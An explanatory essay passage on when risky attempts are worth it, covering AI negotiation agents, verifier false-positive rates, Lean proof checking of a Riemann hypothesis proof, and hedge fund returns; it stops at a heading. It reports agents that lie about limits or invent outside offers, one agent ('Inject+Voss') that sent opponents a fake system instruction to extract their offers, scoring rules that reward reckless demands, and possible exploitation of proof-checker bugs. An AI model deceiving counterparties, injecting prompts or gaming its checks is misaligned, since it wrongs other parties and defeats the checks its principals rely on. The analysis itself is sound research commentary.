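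A TTT-Discover run costs about $500, or two cents per attempt, so failures are cheap. But the method works only when scores vary continuously. If every attempt scores either 100 or 0, all the attempts before the first win score the same and provide no signal for training. TTT-Discover makes many risky attempts, but it succeeds by building on partial successes, which a pure lottery does not offer.

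### Scientists who are allowed to fail

Funders of human research have a similar problem, made harder because scientists worry about their next grant. Gustavo Manso modelled it in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). Over two periods, a worker can use a familiar method, try a new one or do no work. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, it becomes the better choice for the second period. The employer sees the results but not the method.

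A small example shows what is at stake. The familiar method succeeds half the time in each of two years. The new method has a 35% chance of being one that always works, and otherwise never does. A scientist who sticks with the familiar method will average 1 success. One who tries the new method, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, will average

0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025

If the funder drops everyone who fails in the first year, the familiar method averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successes and the new one averages 0.35 × 2 = 0.70. The familiar method is then the better choice for the scientist, even though the new one would produce more science if a first-year failure didn't end the grant.

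Manso showed that the best contract for encouraging such exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Early success is poor evidence of exploration because the familiar method produces it more often. Tolerating failure is not enough, because a worker who does nothing will also fail early. The later reward has to make the effort worthwhile, and the employer has to commit to the arrangement in advance.

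Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect among American life scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its investigators long appointments and wide freedom, and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and predefined goals, and a scientist whose project fails may not get a renewal. Azoulay told MIT News that the researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

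The study followed about 70 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with about 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. It gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records made them plausible Howard Hughes appointees. It then compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment, so that a constant difference in talent would cancel out.

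By this estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the 1% most cited by 96%. Appointed scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. They also moved into newer topics.

Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that the investigators were making riskier bets. That seems plausible, but flops grew about as fast as total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that became major hits rose by about 40%. If the institute had merely picked scientists who were about to improve, we would expect the share of flops to fall. The figures are therefore some evidence against that explanation.

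The study is still weak evidence that tolerating failure caused the hits. Nobody assigned scientists to the two groups at random, and the institute's selectors may have noticed promise that publication records didn't show. An appointment also brings money and prestige, and prestigious authors may attract more citations for the same work. Even if the appointment caused the improvement, the study can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of the appointment's other benefits.

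### When the argument fails

The argument for long shots depends on the assumptions that failed attempts use few resources and can be discarded, that attempts do not all fail for the same reason, and that the searcher can recognise a success. Changing the opening example shows how much each assumption matters.

Suppose that every failure does 3 points of damage, as the hidden-cost agent's failures did. Thirty risky attempts made at the same time produce 28.5 failures on average, so the expected result falls from 78.5 to −7, which is worse than the safe method's 10. Making the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success would still be worthwhile, because it avoids about half of the failures and leaves an expected 33.8. But if each failure does more than about 5.3 points of damage, the expected result of even the first attempt is negative. Some failures can't be discarded at all,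 such as a drug trial that harms its volunteers.

Repeated attempts also help less when they share a weakness. In each row of the next table, a single attempt has a 5% chance of success:

| Why attempts fail | Expected best of 30 |
|---|---|
| Each attempt fails or succeeds independently | 78.5 |
| The approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and then each attempt works 10% of the time | 47.9 |
| The approach has a 10% chance of being sound, and then each attempt works 50% of the time | 10.0 |
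| All attempts depend on one assumption, which has a 5% chance of being true | 5.0 |

In the third row, the risky method only ties with the safe one, and in the last row, the other twenty-nine attempts add nothing. A searcher who knows only the single-attempt success rate can't tell which row applies. This is why it helps to make attempts differ. Wen and colleagues gave each of their research agents its own starting direction, since agents without one tended to settle on similar ideas.

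Finally, a company that cannot tell which of its thirty recipes works must pick one at random, so the result is worth 5 on average, however many recipes it tried. A check that wrongly passes even a few failures can remove much of the benefit of trying many recipes, because failures greatly outnumber wins.

Even a check that always judges the final answer correctly can mislead someone about how well a model reasons. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when k, the number of attempts, is very large, flawed reasoning is more likely to produce a correct answer by chance, and it limits its own tests to 32 attempts. The AIME, an American mathematics contest that many of these studies use, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 0.1% of its problems with one attempt and 23% with 256. On the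 2025 contest, the Llama model that Takashiro and colleagues trained with MaxPO solved 0.6% with one attempt and 35% with 256. Lucky guesses could account for a good part of that 35%.

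## When should a negotiator risk losing the deal?

A failed demand can end the talks and lose a good deal, whereas a company can throw away a failed recipe and try another. A negotiator who makes a bold demand to each of thirty customers can't keep only the best result. Every lost sale counts against the higher prices on the sales that go through.

Suppose the battery company's agent is selling an exclusive licence to a recipe that the company doesn't plan to use. The agent names one price, and the buyer either pays it or leaves. The most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and granting the licence costs the company nothing. At a price of p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p/100, so

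average earnings = p × (1 − p/100)

Raising the price by 1 earns 1 more if the buyer still accepts, but it has a 1% chance of driving away a buyer who would have paid the old price. At a price of 50 these effects cancel, because a 50% chance of gaining 1 is worth as much as a 1% chance of losing 50. The best price is therefore 50, which earns 25 on average.

| Price asked | Chance of a sale | Average price of closed deals | Average earnings |
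|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 75 | 18.75 |
| 95 | 5% | 95 | 4.75 |

If the company scores the agent only on the average price of its closed deals, the agent has no reason to stop at 50. If it asks 95, it scores 95 but earns an average of 4.75 across all talks. If the company scores it on the number of deals, the agent does best by asking for almost nothing. The risk in asking 50 is justified because any safer price earns less on average. The extra risk in asking 95 comes from the scoring rule, which doesn't count failed talks, just as some tests don't count wrong answers.

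Variance in earnings doesn't distinguish justified risk-taking from lottery-style reward hacking. The standard deviation of earnings is 25 at a price of 50 but only about 21 at a price of 95, where nearly every attempt earns nothing. A manager who looked for erratic earnings would wrongly suspect the agent asking 50 instead of the one asking 95.

The seller's best price, 50, also wastes some of the licence's value. The licence is worth 50 to the average buyer, but half the buyers leave at that price. On average, the seller gets 25, the buyer keeps 12.5, and the remaining 12.5 is lost. Some waste of this kind is hard to avoid. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite. The theorem shows that when both sides have private limits, no voluntary bargaining procedure that gives them reason to reveal those limits honestly can, in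 general, guarantee every worthwhile trade. A failed negotiation is therefore weak evidence that the negotiator was bad.

### What the simple sale leaves out

The example assumes that the company gets nothing if the talks fail. Usually it has some other option, which negotiators call a *BATNA* (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). If the alternative is worth w, then

average earnings = p × (1 − p/100) + w × p/100

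and the best price is 50 + w/2. A seller with another offer of 40 should ask 70. A seller with another offer of 90 should ask 95, so the demand that was reckless a moment ago is now correct.

A scoring rule can also make an agent too cautious. If the company has an alternative worth 40 but scores every failure as 0, the agent will ask for 50 and the company will average 45, when it could have had 49. In *Project Deal*, a one-week Anthropic experiment, Claude agents bought and sold goods for the company's employees. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that they closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items. An unsold item is not necessarily a failure, because its owner may value it more than any bidder did.

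A lower demand usually works better when the negotiator expects repeat business. Suppose a buyer has a 90% chance of returning for another licence after each sale, with a new limit each time, but never returns after refusing. Asking 50 each time then earns about 45 in total, while asking 24 earns about 58. An agent scored on one sale at a time would still ask 50.

Concern for reputation can favor either holding firm or compromising. A seller who always cuts the price after a refusal teaches buyers to refuse, so holding firm can be worth a lost sale. But other parties may avoid a negotiator known for extreme demands. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations among AI agents, the agents weighted consistency and compromise most heavily in their criteria for trust.

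### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes the largest experiment on negotiating style, which took place in early 2025. Its 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents held 180,098 negotiations. In a preliminary round, they bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each agent met every other in both roles.

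Talks often failed. The agents reached a deal in 75% of the negotiations over the table, 68% over the chair, 69% over the employment contract and 63% over the rental. An agent without a deal got 0 in the price negotiations and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

Another model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests). The regressions imply these differences in an agent's own earnings when its prompt is 50 points warmer and equally dominant:

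| Negotiation | All talks | Closed deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents came out ahead because they closed more deals. If the organisers had scored only closed deals, warmth would have looked like a handicap in three of the four negotiations. Some of that apparent handicap may arise because a warm agent probably closes some difficult deals that a colder one would lose, and those deals are likely to be less profitable than the rest.

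In the chair and employment contract negotiations, more dominant agents earned more from the deals they closed. Vaccaro and colleagues also write that dominance led to more failed talks, but in their regressions its effect on the deal rate is not significant in any of the four negotiations. The evidence against extreme toughness is clearer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told that only winning mattered. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0", whose prompt combined building rapport with extracting "every drop of value", did well on both deals and earnings.

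These are small effects. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in earnings between individual negotiations. People also chose their own prompts, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways.

Whether to risk losing the deal also depends on what a failed negotiation is worth. In the rental negotiations, each side got about 2,700 points on average from a closed deal and 500 from a failed one. By a rough calculation from the published results, the extra warmth would have stopped helping if failure had been worth about 2,300 points and the agents had behaved the same way. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also matter less against someone with very poor alternatives, who may keep negotiating regardless.

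### Newer agents close almost every deal

Failed talks are much rarer with recent models, at least in simple price negotiations. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,800 cases, each against a simulated buyer or seller that followed fixed rules and had a hidden limit. When a deal was possible, GPT-4o-mini reached one only 52% of the time, while the other twelve models did so between 95% and 99.9% of the time. The MIT results may therefore be partly due to a model that was unusually prone to deadlock.

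Since a failed negotiation was worth 0, a model's overall result is its deal rate multiplied by its average share of the available gain in closed deals. (The available gain is the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's.) Each of these measures has a different winner:

| Agent | Deals closed | Share per closed deal | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
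| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The simple program gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It ties for the best deal rate but obtains little value. The difference between GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the overall measure is within the margin of error, so GLM-5.1's tougher bargaining roughly made up for the deals it lost.

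In a third of the cases, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. Twelve of the models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and the thirteenth agreed in 0.17% of them. A deal rate calculated over all 1,800 cases would have counted the correct refusals as failures.

Agents in other experiments did accept deals they should have refused. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found buyers' agents that went over budget and sellers' agents that sold below cost. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off, even though it knew its own value or cost. An agent that does this needs to risk losing the deal more often.

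Training can teach an agent to take that risk. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

with 0 for failed talks and −1 for offering more than the budget. (This is the formula for cases where a deal is possible.) Early in training the agent's opening offers fell so low that sellers kept walking away, and the reward stalled because the zeros cancelled out the rare bargains. The agent then made milder offers and closed more deals. Later it lowered its opening offers again, but this time it kept closing about 90% of deals.

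The trained agent also faced a seller it had never met in training, GPT-5.4. It closed 75% of deals, with an average reward of 0.41. When GPT-5.4 was the buyer, it closed 91% of deals, but its average reward was 0.18. A principal who counted deals would have chosen GPT-5.4 and given up more than half of the savings. For most buyers, the trained agent's larger savings are worth the extra failures. By these figures, GPT-5.4 would be the better choice only if each failure cost the buyer more than about 1.4 times the gap between the budget and the seller's cost. This might be true for a factory that would have to shut down without the part.

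### Is it a bold demand or a false one?

Asking a high price is honest, since the buyer can see the price and refuse. But a seller who says someone else has offered 90 is making a factual claim. If the claim is true, it explains why the seller can risk asking for 95. If it is false, any extra money comes from misleading the buyer, and the seller also risks being found out.

In one example, the agent that Liu and colleagues trained had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said "I can go no higher". The seller accepted $30. The reward counted the whole saving, with no deduction for the false statement. Other agents have gone further. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found models that invented outside offers. "Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value in the MIT competition, sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to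 list their offers, from first to final, and promised that it would not see the answers.

Whether a deal won by lying is reward hacking depends on the principal. If a company would never authorise lying in its name, the agent has earned a high score for something the company didn't want, and the company may also face a legal claim. If the company is happy to deceive its suppliers, the score matches what it values, but the supplier has still been wronged. The task can even call for deception. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a contest for negotiating programs, plans to reward agents partly for how well they mislead their opponents.

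The MIT competition's scoring discouraged some of this because it included how satisfied the other side felt. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% on that measure, which hurt its overall ranking. But satisfaction is a poor test of honesty, since a victim who never discovers the lie may still be satisfied.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty separately. Five models played both buyer and seller for everyday goods, with up to six rounds of offers, and an AI judge rated the honesty of the side that knew both limits. The average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie and 1 is misleading but technically true. Despite this deception, the side that knew only its own limit usually got the better price, apparently because it made bolder opening offers. About two-thirds of those offers were beyond what the other side could accept, but a refused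 offer used up only one round, so overreaching carried little risk in this game.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, with 0 for no deal. Training it as the seller raised prices by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price was more than the goods were worth to the buyer. The reward had no term for deception. Counting failed talks correctly removed the incentive to lose too many deals, but not the incentive to mislead.

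The results also depended on the opponent. When one trained model played both roles, it closed fewer deals than the untrained model. In one set of these negotiations, the price in closed deals rose by 21% of the available gain. Counting the lost deals, the seller gained only 15% and the buyer lost 22%, so the two sides together lost value. These results come from a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and larger models may respond differently to the same training.

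## How reliable must a check be before a rare win can be believed?

It is easy to tell whether a deal has closed, but a battery recipe can pass a test and still not work. When real successes are rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce more false wins than real ones.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's recipes works. The company's test passes every working recipe, but it also passes 1% of the recipes that don't work. Out of 100,000 recipes, the test passes the 100 that work and 999 of the 99,900 that don't. Only 100 of the 1,099 passing recipes, or about 9%, work.

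*Bayes' rule* gives the general formula. Let p be the true success rate, d the *detection rate* (the share of successes that the check passes) and f the false-positive rate (the share of failures that it passes). Then

chance that a win is real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The top is the share of all attempts that succeed and pass, and the bottom is the share that pass for any reason. With one success in 1,000 attempts and perfect detection, the formula gives:

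| False-positive rate | Chance that a win is real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

The false-positive rate must be well below the true success rate. When the two are equal, about half of all apparent wins are false. A check with a 1% false-positive rate would be good enough for an agent that succeeds half the time, because 99% of its apparent wins would be real.

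A low detection rate weakens confidence in a win less than false positives do. If the test misses half of the working recipes and has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a win is still 83% likely to be real. But the company loses half of its successes, which matters most when it has few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a coding agent that made one attempt at each of 492 software issues. Accepting only the fixes that an AI reviewer approved lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

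The company also needs to know its false-positive rate precisely. If 1.1% of recipes pass, then about one recipe in 1,000 works if the false-positive rate is 1%, but none work if it is 1.1%. The company can measure the rate by testing recipes that it knows are bad. When none of n known failures passes, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so it takes about 30,000 known failures to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

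### What a second check adds

Suppose the company puts the 1,099 passing recipes through a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, all 100 working recipes pass again but only about 10 of the 999 bad ones do, so a recipe that passes both tests is 91% likely to work. A third such test raises this to 99.9%.

But the tests often share a weakness. For example, a contaminated sample might give a good reading on every instrument. The next table assumes that some false wins pass every test and that each further test catches 99% of the rest.

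| False wins that fool every test | Chance that a win is real after two tests | After any number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | Approaches 100% |
| 10% | 48% | At most 50% |
| 50% | 17% | At most 17% |
| All | 9% | 9% |

Even if only a tenth of the false wins pass every test, the company can never be more than about 50% sure that a win is real, however many tests it runs.

AI judges share many of their mistakes. Iyengar reanalysed the verdicts of eight judges on one model's answers to mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of these rates, d/f, which is only 1.8. It would raise a chance of 0.1% to about 0.18%. A majority vote over nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random, was no better. It accepted 95.5% of the right answers and 53.4% of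 the wrong ones, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Extra votes did help on a set of difficult science questions, where using nine votes instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. A majority vote amplifies what most judges already believe about an answer, so it works only where most wrong answers fail to convince most judges. By Iyengar's condition, extra votes make a win less believable if they multiply f by more than they multiply d.

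### Why more attempts can stop helping

Training for the best of many attempts makes sense if someone can recognise the best one. With an imperfect check, the benefit of extra attempts has a ceiling. If an agent makes k attempts and submits a random one of those that pass, Iyengar's formula for a single task is

chance of a real success = (pd/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

where s = pd + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single attempt passes. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The first factor is the chance from Bayes' rule that a pass is real, and further attempts do not change it. With one success in 1,000 attempts, the figures are:

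| Attempts | Perfect check | False-positive rate of 0.01% | False-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% | 9.1% |

A flawed check looks almost perfect after only a few attempts, so a small trial can make a long search seem more promising than it is.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making more attempts. They had models write short programs, checked them with the standard tests from two coding benchmarks, and then used much larger sets of hidden tests to find out which programs worked. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match a single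 attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar found that one benchmark's standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, which was about the share of passing programs that are wrong, because that share also depends on how often the model is right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, about 12% are. A company that switches to a better agent should therefore measure its check's false-positive rate again.

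### Why more attempts can do harm

Making more attempts becomes harmful when false wins do serious damage and some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent faces 50 easy tasks, which it solves on half of its attempts, and 50 hard ones, which it solves on one attempt in 1,000. The check has a false-positive rate of 1%, and the agent stops working on a task as soon as an attempt passes.

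| Attempts allowed per task | Real successes | False wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 100 | 53 | 31 | 22 |

The first ten attempts settle nearly all the easy tasks. After that, the agent works almost entirely on hard tasks, where most passes are false. If a false win does as much harm as a real one does good, allowing 100 attempts is worse than allowing one.

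Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their programming experiments. When a false win did four times as much harm as a real win did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though they treated computing as free. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. False wins increased much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

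A win after many failures is also less believable than an early one, because the failures suggest that the task is hard. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to recheck mathematics solutions that an automatic check had passed. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for problems that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Two AI judges also rechecked the solutions and rejected only 7% to 24%. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that false passes were more common on harder problems, and that generating more solutions did not close the gap between automatic and manual marking.

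Lucky solutions can also end up in training data. When Rao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on solutions from up to two attempts per problem, it averaged 21.7% on five sets of test problems. Allowing up to sixteen attempts tripled the training data, but the average fell to 20.7%. The drop is small, and false passes may not fully explain it, because rare solutions also require larger changes to the model.

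So far the check has only passed or failed each attempt. If the agent instead submits its highest-scoring attempt, accuracy can fall even on a single task. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the case where the scores of right and wrong answers follow two different normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the top score usually belongs to a right answer after a few attempts and to a wrong one after very many. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

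k = exp(gap² / (2 × difference in spread²))

where the gap is between the two averages and the spreads are standard deviations. Suppose the scores of right answers have a spread of 1 and those of wrong answers a spread of 1.5. If right answers average 2 points higher, the crossover comes at about 3,000 attempts. If they average only 1 point higher, it comes at about seven.

### Which checks are good enough?

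Checks differ in how failures get past them, and so in what makes them more reliable.

| Check | How a failure can pass | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A bug in the checker, or the wrong formal statement | Separately written checkers, and experts who read the statement |
| Repeated physical measurement | Noise, or a fault in the instrument or sample | Averaging for noise, another laboratory for faults |
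| Finite test suite | A mistake in a case that no test covers | New tests that the agent has not seen |
| AI judge | Work that is convincing but wrong | A different kind of check |
| Expert opinion | An overlooked step or a shared assumption | More time, and experts from other backgrounds |
| Outcomes that take years | Luck, or some other cause of the outcome | Many cases and a comparison group |

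Repeating a physical measurement quickly makes the result more reliable if the errors are independent. Suppose a working recipe raises a battery's capacity by twice the standard deviation of the noise in one measurement, and the company passes any recipe that appears to achieve at least half that gain. A single measurement would pass 16% of recipes that add no capacity, but averaging sixteen measurements would cut that to 0.003%. If one recipe in 1,000 works, the chance that a passing recipe is a real success rises from 0.5% to 97%.

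Rerunning a fixed set of software tests adds almost no evidence, because an incorrect program that passes once will usually pass every time. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, one program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Tests can also reject correct programs, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out.

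Experts can look for mistakes that no test covers. In the study by Rao and colleagues, experts rejected about twice as many solutions as the stricter AI judge did. But experts also miss mistakes, especially in long arguments, and they are too slow to check thousands of attempts.

Outcomes that take years to observe, such as how well a battery holds its charge after a decade of use, can be the closest measures of true value. The company can't run a ten-year test on each of 1,000 recipes, but it can screen them with a quick test first. A quick test with a 1% false-positive rate would cut the 1,000 recipes to about eleven, of which one on average works. Passing that test alone isn't enough reason to believe a win, but it leaves few enough recipes to make the slow test practical.

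### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. As Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, people claim new proofs every year, and almost all are wrong. Because so few are right, a new claim needs an exceptionally reliable check.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's mathematics library.)

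*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's guidance, and reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. If AI judges had been the only check, a search this long could easily have ended with a convincing but false proof. Lean's checker applies fixed rules to every step and returns the same result for the same proof each time, so resubmitting an invalid proof gains nothing. An invalid proof can pass only if it triggers a bug in the checker.

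Stroebl and colleagues treated a proof checker's approval as a guarantee, but proof checkers can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on flaws in its *kernel*, the small program that checks proofs. AI agents are very good at finding such flaws, according to de Moura (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). An agent under pressure to produce a proof might therefore look for a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but built a new checker partly because of the concern (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

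The new checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. But the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, whose software is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both versions accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's own kernel and several checkers by other developers. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs.

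Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker ran out of its permitted steps on five of the proof's 175,187 files and passed them when he raised the limit. Retrying was not lottery-farming, because extra steps let a checker finish its work but do not make an invalid proof valid.

No checker can verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives the example of a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would discover the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because an agent can prove it and appear to have solved the real problem.

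Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who assumed the Lean code proved the main theorem would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people have little to read, because Mathlib's statement takes only two lines. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Readers also have to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the statement and a proof of a classic theorem about primes from the same project. The statement therefore existed well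 before Alpöge's proof, and nobody wrote it to make the proof easier. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that it is exactly what Alpöge's code proves. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran another check and explained why the formal statements correctly express the intended mathematics.

With other theorems, people have much more to read. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and as of 12 November Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most intricate ones.

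## Can results alone separate skill from luck?

A company that can't check every win thoroughly could judge an agent by its long-run record instead. But when wins are rare, a record becomes informative very slowly. Suppose an agent has a probability p of winning on each of n independent attempts, and every win is worth the same. The number of wins averages np and, if p is small, has a standard deviation of about √(np). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives

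relative error of the estimated average ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of wins, accuracy depends on how many wins the record contains.

| Expected wins | Relative error | Attempts needed if one in 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 32% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10 million |

So it takes about 100,000 attempts to estimate the average to within about 10%. It can take far more if the wins differ in size. For example, if 1% of wins are worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1, the large wins supply about nine-tenths of the value, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 8,300 wins, or 8.3 million attempts.

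Rare losses also make results hard to interpret, because a record may contain none of them. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 on each attempt and a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000, it loses about 1 per attempt on average. It still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without a loss, and its record looks profitable and steady until the first one.

### Copying a skilled manager's returns

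Investors have long faced this problem with hedge funds, which often keep their trading strategies secret. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that no pay scheme based solely on past returns can separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones.

Suppose a skilled manager beats the safe rate of interest by 10% every year. An unskilled manager can copy this record by making a bet each year that returns 10% with probability 1/1.1 (about 91%) and otherwise loses everything. The bet is fair, because 1.1 × 1/1.1 = 1. About 62% of the managers who try this will have a perfect record after five years, since (1/1.1)⁵ ≈ 0.62, and about 39% will have one after ten.

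Each good year multiplies the odds that a manager is skilled by only 1.1. If one manager in ten is skilled and the rest make this bet, a manager with five good years in a row is 15% likely to be skilled, and one with ten in a row is 22% likely. Reaching 95% would take 54 good years in a row.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), shows how a manager can place such a bet in ordinary markets by selling options, without knowing how the skilled manager makes money. Suppose an option pays its buyer $1 if a share index falls below some level by a certain date, and sells for one-eleventh of a dollar. A manager with $100 million can sell 110 million of these options for $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer. It gains 10% if the index stays above the level and loses everything if the index falls below it.

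Copying pays well under the usual "two and twenty" contract, in which the manager takes 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any gains above a benchmark. In Foster and Young's example, a fund starts with $100 million. Over ten years, the skilled manager earns more than $80 million in fees and the unskilled one averages more than $40 million. The unskilled manager's investors earn an average of about 0.4% a year, compared with the safe 5% they could have earned from a government bond.

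Foster and Young add that the manager's intentions hardly matter, because a manager who sincerely believes in a worthless strategy can produce the same returns as a fraud and lose investors the same amount of money.

### Why clawbacks and penalties don't solve it

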